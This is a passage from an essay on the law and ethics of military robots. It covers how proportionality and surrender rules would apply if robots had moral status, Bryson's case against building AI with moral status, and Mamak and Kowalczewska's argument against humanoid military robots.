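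An army might also replace a captured robot by restoring it from a copy made the week before. One robot could then be in a prison camp while the other was fighting. The law would have to treat them as two soldiers, even if both remembered the same enlistment, and the enemy should not be allowed to punish the prisoner for what the other did after the copy was made.

### Precautions and proportionality

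An attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Under the rule of *proportionality*, the attacker must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The deaths of enemy soldiers do not count as harm under this rule, so the deaths of robot soldiers would not count either. Recognising robots as persons would matter more for civilian robots.

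Suppose an attack on a bridge will probably kill two civilians and destroy ten robots that are repairing the town's water pipes. Under current law, the officer has to weigh two deaths and some damage to civilian property against the value of the bridge. If the robots were persons, he would have to weigh twelve deaths, and an attack that is lawful now might become a crime. If each robot mattered a tenth as much as a person, the harm would equal three deaths, but the law has no category between killing a civilian and damaging property.

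The army using the robots would also have to change its precautions. It could no longer order a robot to accept almost certain destruction to spare one civilian. It could ask a robot to take only the kind of risk it asks of its soldiers.

### Holding a hopeless position

The laws of war regulate how soldiers treat the enemy much more than the dangers their own commanders may order them into. Armies have their own rules about those dangers. The American military's Code of Conduct forbids commanders to surrender their troops while they "still have the means to resist", which suggests that commanders may surrender once those means are gone.

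Suppose ten robots hold a bridge while 200 soldiers retreat across it, and the last soldier crosses at noon. If the robots are equipment, the commander can leave them firing until the enemy destroys them, just to use up the enemy's ammunition. If they are persons, he may still be justified in ordering them to hold until noon, provided he would give human soldiers the same order. After noon, Strawser's principle requires him to let them withdraw or surrender unless he has another goal important enough to justify the risk to them.

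Dog-like robots would have a weaker claim. The commander could use them to cover the retreat even if he would not use soldiers, but he should call them back at noon if he could do so without endangering anyone. It would be wrong to leave them burning on the bridge just to avoid sending a radio signal.

### Building robots that nobody can wrong

Armies could avoid most of these problems by never building a robot with moral status. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2018, in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, that people could build AI systems that are moral agents or moral patients, but should not. She concluded that people are obliged not to build AI to which they would have obligations. Her position goes further than Schwitzgebel's advice, which concerns machines whose status is debatable. She would object to building a robot even if everyone agreed that it was a moral patient and treated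 it well.

A military engineer who followed Bryson would choose the simplest design that does the job. A cart can avoid explosions with one number for nearby danger, and does not need lasting memories of being hurt or a general wish to survive. Leaving out feelings is enough on DeGrazia's account, but not if desires or self-government also matter morally. A cautious engineer would therefore leave out all three where possible, and check again whenever new software made the robot more independent.

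Mamak and Kowalczewska report that Bryson also wants robots to have a form that does not provoke emotional responses their nature does not justify. They think this rule is too broad for companion robots but right for military ones, where a mistaken emotional response can get people killed.

They argue that armies justify robots by saying they save human lives, but giving robots a human shape puts lives at risk. One danger is that a soldier may mistake a person for a robot and shoot at that person. Soldiers have to decide quickly and from far away, because an armed robot may kill them if they let it come close. A soldier may also be more willing to fire if he thinks the target is a robot, since many people would rather destroy equipment than kill someone.

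Mamak and Kowalczewska add that a soldier who murdered a civilian could claim he had mistaken her for a robot. A genuine mistake of fact can be a defence to a war crime, just as it can be a defence for a hunter who shoots a man in the bushes after reasonably taking him for a boar. A false claim of this kind is easier to believe the more human the robots look.

The other danger is that soldiers might become attached to a robot and hesitate to sacrifice it to save a person, or risk their own lives to rescue it. The evidence for this is weaker. Nijssen found such reluctance toward robots in stories, and Carpenter's bomb-disposal operators denied having any, though their robots had no human face. Mamak and Kowalczewska accept that soldiers also grow fond of robots that don't look human, and expect a non-human shape to reduce this danger but not remove it.

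When they wrote, no army had humanlike robots on the battlefield, but Brave1's competition for humanoid designs could change that. Suppose such a robot, as tall as a man, has been fighting in a ruined village. For two seconds, a Russian soldier sees an upright figure in a doorway 300 metres away. It could be the robot, a Ukrainian soldier, or an old man who refused to leave his home. If the soldier waits to find out, the robot may shoot him. The law requires him to treat the figure as a civilian if he is in doubt, but the robot has made obeying that rule more dangerous. The old man bears much of the added risk without having been asked.

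Soldiers facing humanoid robots would also find it harder to surrender to enemy machines, or to trust a figure with its hands up, since it might be a robot imitating a man. Mamak and Kowalczewska note that an army may lawfully disguise robots as its own soldiers to deceive the enemy, but commits a war crime if it makes them resemble civilians, the wounded or medical staff. An army might break that rule by accident if a coat made its humanoid robot look like a civilian.

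A human shape has practical advantages because people built stairs, doors and vehicles for human bodies, as Mamak and Kowalczewska acknowledge. But a robot with four legs can climb stairs, and an arm on a tracked base can open a door. If a task really needs two legs and two hands, engineers could still make the robot's outline less human, for instance by replacing the head with cameras on a wide bar. They could test the design by showing soldiers brief images of it through a thermal sight and counting how often the soldiers mistook it for a person. Painting the robot orange would be simpler, but armies would not want to make it so easy to hit.

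Making robots look like machines would have a drawback if one of them could suffer. People care more about AIs with humanlike bodies, so soldiers would be slower to notice that something was wrong with a boxy robot on tracks. Mamak and Kowalczewska's advice therefore works best for armies that also follow Bryson's. An army that followed only the advice about shape would protect the old man in the doorway, but it might also build a robot that could be wronged and make that robot easier to ignore.
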